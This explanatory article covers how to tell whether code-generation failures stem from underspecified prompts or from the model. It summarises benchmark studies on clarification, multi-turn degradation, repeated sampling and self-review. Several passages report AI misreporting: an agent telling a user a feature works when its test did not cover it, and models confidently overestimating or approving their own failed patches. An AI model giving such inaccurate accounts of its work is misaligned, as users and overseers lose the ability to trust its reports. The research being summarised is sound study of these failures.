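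The model, its settings, its tools and any instruction files must stay the same. Each run should start in a new conversation. With a coding agent, the owner also has to restore the project's files to their state before the first attempt, or the agent may find its old program and build on it.

The owner should run the same tests on every program, and the test carts shouldn't appear in the prompt as examples. Besides the three-item cart, the owner could try one with items at $25 and $20. That cart costs $40.50 if the discount applies to the order and $45.00 if it applies to single items.

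A few runs are enough when the difference is large. Suppose the original prompt fails all five of its runs and the completed prompt passes all five. If the prompts were equally good, the five passes would all fall on the completed one only once in 252 times. With three runs of each, the same split would happen by chance once in 20 times. If the original passes two of five runs and the completed prompt passes four, the owner has learned little, because equally good prompts would give a result at least that favourable to the completed one about a quarter of the time.

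### Making clear descriptions unclear

Researchers usually run this test in reverse, starting with a complete description and introducing a flaw, so they know exactly what the model is missing. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues did this in *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) with HumanEval and with MBPP, a set of 974 short Python exercises. GPT-4 wrote an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each description. Five researchers reviewed these versions and judged that 85% sounded natural and 93% had the intended flaw. The team corrected the rest, and seven models then wrote code from every version.

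One exercise is to calculate the volume of a triangular prism. When the description left out "triangular", the model wrote a function that required the user to supply the area of the base. The ambiguous version described the prism as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the model's function calculated only the area of a triangle.

The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems that three of the models solved.

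| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |

Most of the failed programs ran without an error message. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran but gave wrong results rose from 24% with the original descriptions to 54% with the incomplete ones and 65% with the ambiguous ones.

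These drops probably overstate the effect of missing information, because the damaged descriptions also used different words and the study had no reworded version that kept all the facts. "Three-sided form stretched across a distance" is a strange way to describe a prism, even apart from what it leaves out. Larbi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have memorised some of the original problems during training and failed to recognise them in new words. The contradictory descriptions measure a different problem, since no program can satisfy two conflicting statements and the tests accept only the original behaviour.

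The researchers also asked the models to sort clear descriptions from unclear ones. The best score was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so asking one of these models whether a prompt was complete would have been a poor substitute for running the test.

### Deleting details without rewriting the rest

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, avoided most of the rewording problem by only deleting text. Two PhD students removed one to three details from each of 419 problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition tasks. For each detail, they wrote down the question that would recover it and the answer. The model could ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds, before it wrote the code. If its question matched one the students had written, it received the answer. Otherwise it was told that nothing was ambiguous on that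 point.

GPT-5 solved 41.1% of the shortened tasks and 52.5% of the complete ones. Restoring the missing details therefore lowered its failure rate from 58.9% to 47.5%, a net reduction of about 19% in the number of failures.

GPT-5 scored 41.1% on the shortened prompts when it could ask questions, and it asked an average of 0.70 per task. The models did worse when they couldn't ask, so supplying the missing information would probably remove a larger share of the failures in that case.

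The 52.5% also appears to come from a sample of 80 tasks rather than all 419. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored 50.0% on the complete tasks, which would mean solving 209.5 of the 419. All seven published scores for complete tasks are multiples of 1.25%, allowing for rounding, as they would be with 80 tasks. With so few tasks, chance could move GPT-5's score by about 11 points either way, nearly as much as the whole gain, so the 19% is better as an example of the calculation than as an estimate. All six models in the study did better on the complete tasks, by 7.8 to 19.8 points, but that could partly reflect an easier sample.

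### Scoring the model's questions

The shortened tasks needed about 1.6 questions on average, so GPT-5 asked fewer than half that many. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 per task without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it. Fang and colleagues use two scores to measure how good the questions were.

The Turn-discounted Key Question Rate is higher when a model asks the right questions early. A question on the students' list earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points in round *i*, which is 1 point in the first round, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The score is the total divided by the highest total possible in that number of rounds. Suppose the shop's prompt lacks two details. A model that asks an irrelevant question, then asks what the $40 applies to, and then starts coding scores 0.63 ÷ 1.63, or 0.39. A model that asks only about the $40 scores 1, the maximum, even though one detail is still missing.

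Optimal Round Adherence covers that weakness by penalising a model that asks too few or too many questions. The formula is

exp(−(*n* − *K*)² / 2σ²),

where *n* is the number of rounds in which the model asks a question, *K* is the number of missing details plus one, and σ is about 0.425*K*. The extra one stands for the round in which the model writes the code. But *n* as defined leaves that round out, so a model that asks exactly one question when one is needed scores only 0.5.

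DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on both measures, scoring 0.30 and 0.50, while GPT-5 scored 0.21 and 0.26. When a task lacked two details, the best model asked for both only 8% of the time. Models were fairly good at asking about units and decimal places, but none asked more than 12.5% of the needed questions about comparison rules, such as how to break a tie.

### Reminders that look like missing facts

Two of the failures that Fang and colleagues describe show how the completed-prompt test can blame the prompt for a model's mistake.

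In one task, a stack holds 100 cards, each labelled 0. The program receives up to 100 instructions, each to put a new card on top or to remove the top card and print its number. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack never runs out. A model that had solved the complete task then wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed when it tried to remove a card.

The shortened prompt still said that the stack starts with 100 cards, and 100 instructions can't remove more than that. The deleted sentence followed from this, so a competent programmer didn't need it.

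The other task is to make the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same in both directions) that begins with a given string of letters. The students deleted an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA. The prompt still specified the shortest palindrome, but the model's new program turned ABC into ABCCBA, which is longer.

Both programs are wrong under every reading of the shortened prompt, so the model caused the errors, even though restoring the text fixed them. The restored text supplied something the model could have worked out without it. To avoid blaming the prompt for such errors, users can first check whether the original program is wrong under every reading of the prompt. They can also have the reworded prompt repeat a fact already in the original. If the repetition fixes the program, the model had failed to use information it was already given.

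### Tasks that change in both directions

GPT-5's gain of 11.4 points is a net figure, because a longer prompt can also break a program that used to work. The scores would be the same whether the restored details fixed 11.4 tasks in every 100 and broke none, or fixed 20 and broke 8.6. The details would have fixed 19% of the failures in the first case and 34% in the second.

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the two results for each task. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) did so for ten models in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. They damaged the descriptions in HumanEval and in 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks by removing one constraint, replacing precise words with vaguer ones, or adding typing and formatting errors. The paired table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on the LiveCodeBench tasks with full descriptions and with one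 constraint removed. The counts of 69 and 54 come from the paper, and the other two are estimated from its pass rates.

| | Passes without the constraint | Fails without the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the complete prompt | About 470 | 69 |
| Fails with the complete prompt | 54 | About 462 |

Adding the missing constraint to the prompt fixed 69 of the about 531 tasks Claude had failed without it, or 13%. It also broke 54 tasks Claude had previously passed, so the net gain was 15 tasks, less than 3% of the original failures.

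The constraint may not have caused all of these changes. Each prompt ran only once, and a second run can give a different program. Akli and colleagues set the models to pick the most likely token at every step, which reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. If each of the 123 changes had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 69 to 54 would happen about one time in five. So the table is weak evidence that the constraints helped Claude overall. For a single task, only repeated runs of both versions can show whether a change is dependable.

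Removing a constraint lowered the average score by 11.8 points on HumanEval and 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. A competition problem often gives the same fact in its description, its list of constraints and its examples, so a model can still find a fact that is missing from one of them. A HumanEval problem is usually a sentence or two, so it repeats less. The weaker models also solved so few LiveCodeBench tasks that their scores could not fall much.

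ClarifyCodeBench draws on the same collection but shows larger drops, probably because its editors chose details that mattered and removed up to three of them. Many of the constraints in the other study were limits on the size of a number, which often don't affect what the program should do. The shop owner's request has no examples or list of constraints that could supply missing details, so in this respect it is more like a HumanEval problem.

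### When a detail does harm

In some tasks, the model did better without the detail. Akli and colleagues give the example of a problem about cities joined by roads, with only one route between any two cities. The program has to find the length of the shortest trip that visits them all.

The traveller must use every road twice, except those on the route from the first city to the last, which they use once. So the answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of the longest route. In the problem's example, the roads add up to 9 and the longest route is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. Given the complete prompt, the model wrote a program that instead subtracted the length of the longest single road, which is 4, and returned 14.

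The researchers then deleted a line saying that each road's length is between 1 and 10⁹. The model found the longest route, and its new program passed. Akli and colleagues believe that the limit, combined with the prompt's warning "Beware overflow" (numbers growing too large for the computer to store), had led the model to use a memorised shortcut. Without the limit, they suggest, the model worked the answer out from the layout of the roads.

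This explanation is plausible, but one run of each version can't confirm it. A better test would delete only the warning, or only the limit, and run each version several times. Either way, the original error came from the model, since the prompt stated the task fully and its example gave the answer 11.

Vaguer words sometimes helped too. In a problem about exchanging currencies, the model's program returned 3 when the right answer was 5. After the researchers changed "currency" to "resource" and "countries" to "entities", the model wrote a correct program, though the new words added no facts. A user who made these changes while also supplying missing information could easily have credited the information for the improvement, unless they also tested a prompt with only the wording changed.

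Akli and colleagues found 69 LiveCodeBench tasks in which vaguer wording turned a failure into a pass for at least two models. In 33 of them, no other model got worse. Removing a constraint had the same effect in 27 tasks, and in 14 of those no other model got worse. They take this as a sign that the original prompts contained misleading words or details.

The counts are less impressive when compared with chance. Across the ten models, vaguer wording turned 411 failures into passes. If each model's gains had fallen on tasks at random, about 58 tasks would have improved for two or more models. For removed constraints, the expected number is about 31, more than the 27 the study found. Individual words may still mislead a model, but the overlap between models is weak evidence that they do. Akli and colleagues describe their study as generating hypotheses rather than confirming them.

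If a prompt does worse after the user adds the missing information, the user should rerun both versions before concluding that the addition hurt. If the difference persists, the next step is to remove the added details one at a time.

### Failures that remain

GPT-5 failed 47.5% of the ClarifyCodeBench tasks even when the prompt was complete. Some of these failures may have had causes other than the model's limits.

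Fang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, so an occasional slip counts as a failure even if the model would usually succeed. They also limited output to 8,192 tokens for models that reason before answering and 1,024 for the others. A model can reach its limit before it finishes the program, and might succeed with a higher one. Some tests may be faulty, as OpenAI found in its audits of other benchmarks. A prompt can also lack a fact or contain a phrase that misleads the model, even if its editors consider it complete.

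The opposite mistake is also possible, because LiveCodeBench problems are public and a model may have filled some gaps from memory, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django task.

If the completed prompt keeps producing the $100.00 total, the owner should check that the word "orders" reached the model and that its answer wasn't cut off. If both checks pass, the best conclusion is that this model, with these settings and tools, gets the discount wrong even when it has the rule.

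### The same facts in separate messages

When an answer is wrong, most people type the missing fact as the next message instead of starting again. The model then receives that fact only after it has already written a program. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

The researchers split complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the first message asks for a function that checks whether a bank account ever falls below zero. Later messages give the input format (a list of transactions), the starting balance (0) and what the function should return. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The model being tested could answer after each message and was scored on its best answer.

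To control for the rewording, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. If splitting the instructions had lost information, or if the new wording had confused the models, scores would have fallen here too, but they stayed at 95.1% of their original level on average. When the pieces arrived one by one, scores fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. The table shows the scores of four models on the Python tasks, averaged over ten runs of each instruction.

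| Model | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of receiving facts gradually. The model has everything it needs by the end of the conversation, so a lasting gap in the prompt can't explain the drop in performance. A lack of programming skill can't explain it either, because the model's success with the bulleted list shows that it can do the task.

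Across repeated runs, a model's best scores fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its best and worst scores more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to write a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and keep building on that solution after the facts had contradicted it.

Under the definitions used here, this is a model-caused error, since a competent programmer would revise the program when a new requirement arrived. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blaming a mismatch between how people express themselves and how models interpret them. The simulated user never says that an assumption is wrong, so the model may take the next fragment as approval of what it has written. They also argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone,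 because the user's words leave out information the model needs.

Their point about passive users is good. "No, the $40 applies to the whole order" is a clearer correction than "The $40 is for the order". But the claim about missing information doesn't fit this experiment, where the models did well when given the same pieces in a list. Training also seems to help a lot. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer a series of partial messages as they would answer the complete instruction. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

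Newer models do somewhat better, but the problem remains. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the average accuracy loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. The retest predates the leading models of late 2026.

Splitting a request across messages doesn't always make the results worse. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building web pages, Qwen3-Coder did better with all the requests in a single prompt, but GPT-4o did better with one at a time. FeatureLoop's agents also did better with requests in stages. The type of task probably matters. A request for another part of a web page may leave the existing parts unchanged, whereas a new piece of information in Laban's coding tasks can change the whole function. When his team had models translate a document a few sentences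 at a time, which requires little revision of earlier work, the models' scores hardly changed.

### Why the rerun needs a new conversation

Restating everything in the old conversation recovers only part of the lost performance. Laban and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on four kinds of task, including code. The model scored 59.1 when the pieces of a request arrived separately, 76.6 when a final message repeated them all, and 90.9 when it got the same list in a new conversation.

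Long conversations can also damage code that used to work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changes to 542 programs. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later rounds rarely restored it.

If the shop owner replies "I meant the whole order" and still gets $100.00, the model may still be able to write the discount correctly. The owner can check by pasting the completed prompt into a new conversation. If that works, the model can follow the rule, and the correction failed because of how the model handled the earlier messages.

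For a longer session, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result. The owner should read that summary before using it, because the model may list its own assumption, that the discount applies to single items, as one of the owner's requirements.

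## Asking the same thing several times

The shop owner can also send the original request several times and see whether the programs differ. Suppose three of five programs charge $94.50 for the three items and two charge $100.00. This may mean that the request has two readings and the model is picking between them.

Several research teams have built tools on the idea that programs generated from the same prompt behave differently when the prompt is unclear and alike when it is clear. If so, a user can detect a gap in the prompt without knowing what is missing or what the right answer is. The idea holds on average but fails for many individual prompts.

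### Grouping programs by behaviour

For this test, the user has the same model write *k* programs from the same prompt, each in a new conversation. The user then runs them all on a shared set of inputs and groups two programs together if their outputs match every time, even if their code differs. A program that adds up the prices in a loop goes in the same group as one that uses a built-in sum if both charge $94.50.

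No general method can check that two programs agree on every possible input, so researchers compare them on a set of test inputs instead, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) explains. If the only test input is a cart with a single $50 item, both readings of the discount give the same result, and all the programs land in one group. A harmless difference can also split a group, for example if one program returns the number 94.5 and another returns the text "$94.50".

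*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses the groups to decide when a model should ask a question. It has the model suggest test inputs, makes more by changing these slightly, and runs the sampled programs on all of them. If the programs' outputs match on each input, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise it gives the model one program from each group and has it write questions about the differences. For a request to sort a list, it asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending.

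ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short Python tasks as unclear. GPT-4 solved 80.80% of the tasks when people answered its questions, up from 70.96%. But these people could see the tests and expected results, so their answers may have helped more than a real user's would.

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that rewrites an unclear request instead of asking the user about it. SpecFix groups 20 programs that a model wrote for the same request and checks them against any examples the request includes. One request said to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Its example showed that the vowels needed both changes, but 90% of DeepSeek-V3's programs swapped the case of the consonants only. SpecFix added the word "Additionally" between the two steps, and every new program was correct.

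Most of SpecFix's benefit came from the examples. In a test with GPT-4o, rewriting requests only to reduce variation raised the success rate by 0.9% of its original level. Rewriting them only to fit the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%.

### Separating the prompt's share from the model's

Programs can vary because the request is unclear or because the model is unsure how to carry it out. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a way to separate the two. They measure variation as entropy,

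H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Entropy is 0 when all the answers fall in one group and 1 bit when they split evenly between two.

The method adds different clarifications to the request, collects several answers to each version and pools them. Then

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X ⊕ C)].

Here X is the request, C is a clarification, X ⊕ C is the two together, and Y is the answer. The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the pooled answers. The last term is the entropy of the answers to each clarified version, averaged over the versions, and it measures the uncertainty that remains after clarification. The middle term, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that clarification removes.

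In the shop example, one clarification could be that the $40 applies to the order, and another that it applies to each item. Suppose the two clarifications are equally likely and the model always follows the one it is given. Half the pooled answers are then $94.50 and half are $100.00, so the total entropy is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. The answers within each clarified version all agree, so the remaining entropy is 0 and clarification removes the whole bit.

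The table compares this case with two in which the model follows the clarifications less reliably.

| Answers when the $40 applies to the order | Answers when it applies to each item | Total | Disappears | Remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $94.50 | All $100.00 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 80% $94.50, 20% $100.00 | 80% $100.00, 20% $94.50 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Half $94.50, half $100.00 | Half $94.50, half $100.00 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

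The pooled answers split evenly in all three cases, so counting groups wouldn't distinguish them.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that the remaining part is 0 whenever the answers to each clarified version agree, even if the model is wrong. If every answer charged $115.50, there would be no uncertainty at all.

The method also depends on good clarifications. Hou and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5 on pairs of factual questions, one ambiguous and one clear, and checked how often the ambiguous question scored higher. Ordinary entropy, measured without clarifications, ranked about 55% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The part of the entropy that clarification removes ranked 72% correctly when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 90% when the researchers used the dataset's own. The experiment included no coding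 tasks, but it suggests that listing a question's possible readings detects ambiguity better than repeating the question.

### When every program makes the same wrong choice

Unclear prompts usually increase variation. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models write five programs for clear and ambiguous versions of the same tasks. On one set of 164 tasks, the share of program pairs with different test results rose from 14% for clear requests to 28% for ambiguous ones with GPT-4, and from 7% to 17% with DeepSeek-V3. On a harder set, 23% of GPT-4's program pairs differed in their results even when the request was clear. Results from CodeLlama, the weakest model, differed slightly more often on that set's clear requests than on its ambiguous ones.

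These averages can hide prompts for which the results don't vary. Richter and Papadakis looked for such prompts with three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They call it *semantic collapse* when repeated runs of one prompt all produce programs that behave alike. The collapse is benign if the programs do what the user intended and detrimental if they don't. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which kind it is.

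The researchers used 378 tasks from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 182 recent ones from LiveCodeBench. They compared the original descriptions with Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of the MBPP tasks and Akli and colleagues' underspecified versions of the HumanEval and LiveCodeBench tasks. By default, each model wrote ten programs per description, and the researchers grouped the programs using each benchmark's own test inputs.

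MBPP/294, one of the original tasks, is the earlier example of finding the maximum in a list that mixes numbers and text. For a list containing 3, 4.5 and "pear", the tests would require 3, the largest whole number, but all of Claude's programs would return 4.5, the largest number of any kind. ClarifyGPT would find a single group, classify the description as clear and return a wrong program.

Such cases were common. On the underspecified versions of MBPP, all ten programs behaved the same way in 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and the version. All ten were wrong in 23% to 55% of tasks, compared with 10% to 11% for the original descriptions.

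The upper end of that range probably overstates the problem for ordinary unclear requests. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate of detrimental collapse was 23% with ambiguous descriptions, 32% with incomplete ones and 50% with contradictory ones, which no program can satisfy. Some of the other programs counted as wrong may follow a reasonable reading of the description that the tests reject. But a user who wanted the original behaviour would still get the wrong program, and would see no variation between the answers that might reveal the mistake.

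The other benchmarks gave different results. On HumanEval, detrimental collapse affected about 3% of the original tasks, and underspecification raised the rate by a factor of 1.1 to 3.7. On LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse affected 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and underspecification did not raise the rate. LiveCodeBench tasks are hard, so many of the repeated errors probably come from the model's limits rather than from missing information.

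Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had agents attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed. The same happened on 33 tasks for Llama 4, 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most tasks, either all five runs succeeded or none did.

Mehta attributes the repeated failures to repeated misreadings, because the failed fixes for a task resembled one another. But Mehta compared them with fixes for unrelated tasks, and any two fixes for the same bug are likely to share some code. Faulty tests could also explain some of the failures. All four models failed every attempt at the same eight tasks, and OpenAI's audit had found many flawed tasks in this benchmark.

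### Where clarification stalls

Richter and Papadakis also tested how much ClarifyGPT's approach helps with underspecified descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to ten programs and asked a question if they behaved differently. A language model with access to the intended behaviour answered as the user. The exchange continued until all the programs behaved alike.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the percentage of tasks where, before any question was asked, all the programs were wrong in the same way.

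| Description | Solved without questions | Solved after questions | Solved with the original description | All wrong, so no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 23.0 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 32.3 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 | 49.7 |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 |

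On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the first question raised the success rate from 36.4% to 46.8%. About three more rounds added only 4.5 points, which left the model 24.5 points below its score with the original descriptions.

Part of this gap comes from tasks on which the model asked no questions because its programs all made the same wrong choice. On others, it asked about the wrong thing, because its questions are about differences between the programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, it will ask about empty lists.

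The share of ambiguous tasks whose programs were all wrong rose from 23.0% before any question to 37.3% after one and 48.7% at the end. This rise doesn't show that the questions made the programs worse. An exchange ends only when the programs agree, so every task that the model fails ends with programs that are all wrong. The model solved 51.3% of the tasks, so the other 48.7% ended this way.

### How many runs are enough?

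A few runs can easily miss a behaviour that the model produces only occasionally. Suppose a fraction ε of the programs a model would write for a prompt fall outside the main group. The chance that *k* independent runs all miss them is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the user needs

k = ⌈log(δ) / log(1 − ε)⌉

runs, where the brackets mean rounding up. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, set out this bound, and Richter and Papadakis apply it to semantic collapse.

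With δ = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.05) / log(0.9) ≈ 28.4, or 29 runs, for ε = 0.1 and 299 runs for ε = 0.01. At the same δ, up to 45% of future programs could still behave differently after five identical programs, and up to 26% after ten. If a model's programs split 90 to 10, as DeepSeek-V3's did on the request about vowels, five runs would all agree 59% of the time.

Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 runs of every MBPP task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with $1.30 for one run of each. That is about a dollar per task, which may be affordable for one important request but not for every function in a large project. Smaller increases help less. Increasing the runs from ten to 25 lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse on the original MBPP tasks from 11.1% to 8.5%. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, from 0.2 to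 1.0 lowered the rate from 15.1% to 10.3% at no extra cost.

More runs can't reveal an interpretation that the model's code never follows. The bound covers only what the same model would do with the same prompt and settings, as measured on the chosen inputs. For example, if a model always wrote code for MBPP/294 that returned the largest number of any kind, 300 runs would still produce a single group.

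Using several models finds more disagreement, but much of it is unrelated to the prompt. On Yang and colleagues' harder tasks, programs from different models conflicted in 57% of pairs when the request was ambiguous and in 51% when it was clear.

### Asking for programs that differ

If the programs never vary, the user can ask the model to write one for each reading of the request. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, had models list the points that a request left open, write two programs that differed on one of them, and find an input for which the programs gave different results. For example, two programs that calculate the volume of a sphere may return the same result for a radius of 3.5, but for a radius of −2, one reports an error and the other returns −33.51.

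Each of Mitsui's 40 tasks had one deliberate gap and two reference programs that filled it differently. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found an input that made the two programs behave differently for 37 of the tasks. But of 600 ordinary test suites that models wrote for the same tasks, 42.7% had no test that distinguished the programs.

But models also list many gaps that don't matter. When Mitsui had a model review the requests for possible misunderstandings, it always found the deliberate gap. However, it typically listed seven points, and only 17% of all the points concerned that gap. The shop owner could ask for a program for each reading of "10% off over $40", along with a cart for which the programs give different totals, but would still have to decide which differences matter.

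### What variation and agreement show

When two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin and colleagues use this to show that the chance that two programs disagree is at most twice the chance that one program is wrong. If 40% of pairs disagree on the shop's cart, at least 20% of the programs charge the wrong total. This bound applies only when a task has a single right output for each input.

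Agreement is much weaker evidence. In Valentin and colleagues' tests of 16 models, disagreement among ten programs flagged only about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Using 50 programs raised the share by eight percentage points. *Functional Entropy* (2026) notes that a confidence score based on variation is highest whenever all the programs agree, even if they are wrong.

The totals themselves can tell the shop owner more than the number of groups.

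| Totals from five runs of the original request | What they show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| $94.50 three times, $100.00 twice | The model is uncertain | Whether the request is unclear or the model follows a clear one unreliably |
| $94.50 four times, $115.50 once | The model made a slip, since no reading allows a surcharge | Whether the request also has a gap that the other four programs happened to fill correctly |
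| $100.00 five times | The model strongly favours one behaviour | Whether the request lacks the rule or the model ignores it |
| $94.50 five times | The model strongly favours the behaviour the owner wants | Whether the request is clear enough for another model |

Variation in the answers therefore shows that the model is uncertain, but not why. If the answers agree, the prompt may still be unclear and the answer may still be wrong. When some or all of the programs charge $100.00, the owner still needs to run the prompt with the missing word added to find out whether leaving it out was part of the cause.

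## Can the model check its own code?

Suppose the shop's request does say "orders over $40" and the program still charges $100.00 for the three items. The model caused the error, but the owner doesn't know whether it is unable to write the rule correctly or is able to and missed its own mistake. If it only missed the mistake, pointing it out may be enough for the model to fix it.

Checking code involves finding errors by rereading it, finding errors by running it, and reporting the results truthfully. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, an agent may run a test correctly, see it pass, and then tell the user that a feature works even though the test didn't cover that feature.

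### Noticing an error by rereading

Early research on rereading was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to judge their own answers to reasoning questions without outside help, and that their revisions often made the answers worse. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, concluded that self-correction worked mainly when models had reliable outside feedback or special training.

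A wrong answer can survive a review because the model fails to detect that it is wrong, or because it can't find and fix the mistake. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested the second possibility separately by telling eight open models which of their answers to maths, science and common-sense questions were wrong. Each model then looked for its first faulty step and restarted from the step before it. This produced gains of 15–31%, so the models could fix some of their mistakes once told that a mistake existed, though none of the tasks involved programming.

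In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested whether models notice mistakes in code. In their benchmark, an agent carries out 20 requests in a row on one Python project, and hidden tests grade the code for each request. They collected 1,090 wrong programs from ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and paired each with a correct program that the same model had written for the same request on another try. All ten models then judged every program without knowing which model had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

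The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Choosing a stricter reviewer therefore mostly trades one kind of mistake for the other.

The 53% figure is for hard cases. An agent had submitted each wrong program as finished, usually after running some tests, so the most obvious errors were probably gone. Some of the programs counted as wrong may have been acceptable. GPT-5.6 reviewed the evidence on the benchmark's failed requests and flagged a possibly faulty test or description in a third of them, although it hadn't run the code.

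Cuadron and Gupta also falsely told two models that their correct code had failed an outside check. GPT-5.6 left its code unchanged in only 1.4% of these cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.7%. The models may have made changes because the message included an instruction to fix the program. About 98% of the programs still passed afterwards.

### Overconfidence before, during and after the work

A model that could judge its own work could at least warn the user which answers to distrust. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, one copy of a model worked as the agent, and a second copy estimated the agent's chance of success. The second copy could read the project's files but couldn't run the code. Before the work it saw only the task, during the work it saw the agent's steps so far, and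 afterwards it saw the finished patch.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

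Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%. GPT and Claude were also overconfident at that stage, though less so than after the work.

The estimates of success fell during the work about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop is weak evidence of growing self-knowledge. Claude's average dropped below its true success rate, then rose to 61% when the second copy saw a finished patch. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the estimate was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. The finished patch looked sensible and the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

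An overconfident model's estimates would still be useful if they were higher for its successes than for its failures. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. For estimates made after the work, the figures were 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. For estimates made before the work, when the models had less information, the figures were slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53, but chance could explain the differences.

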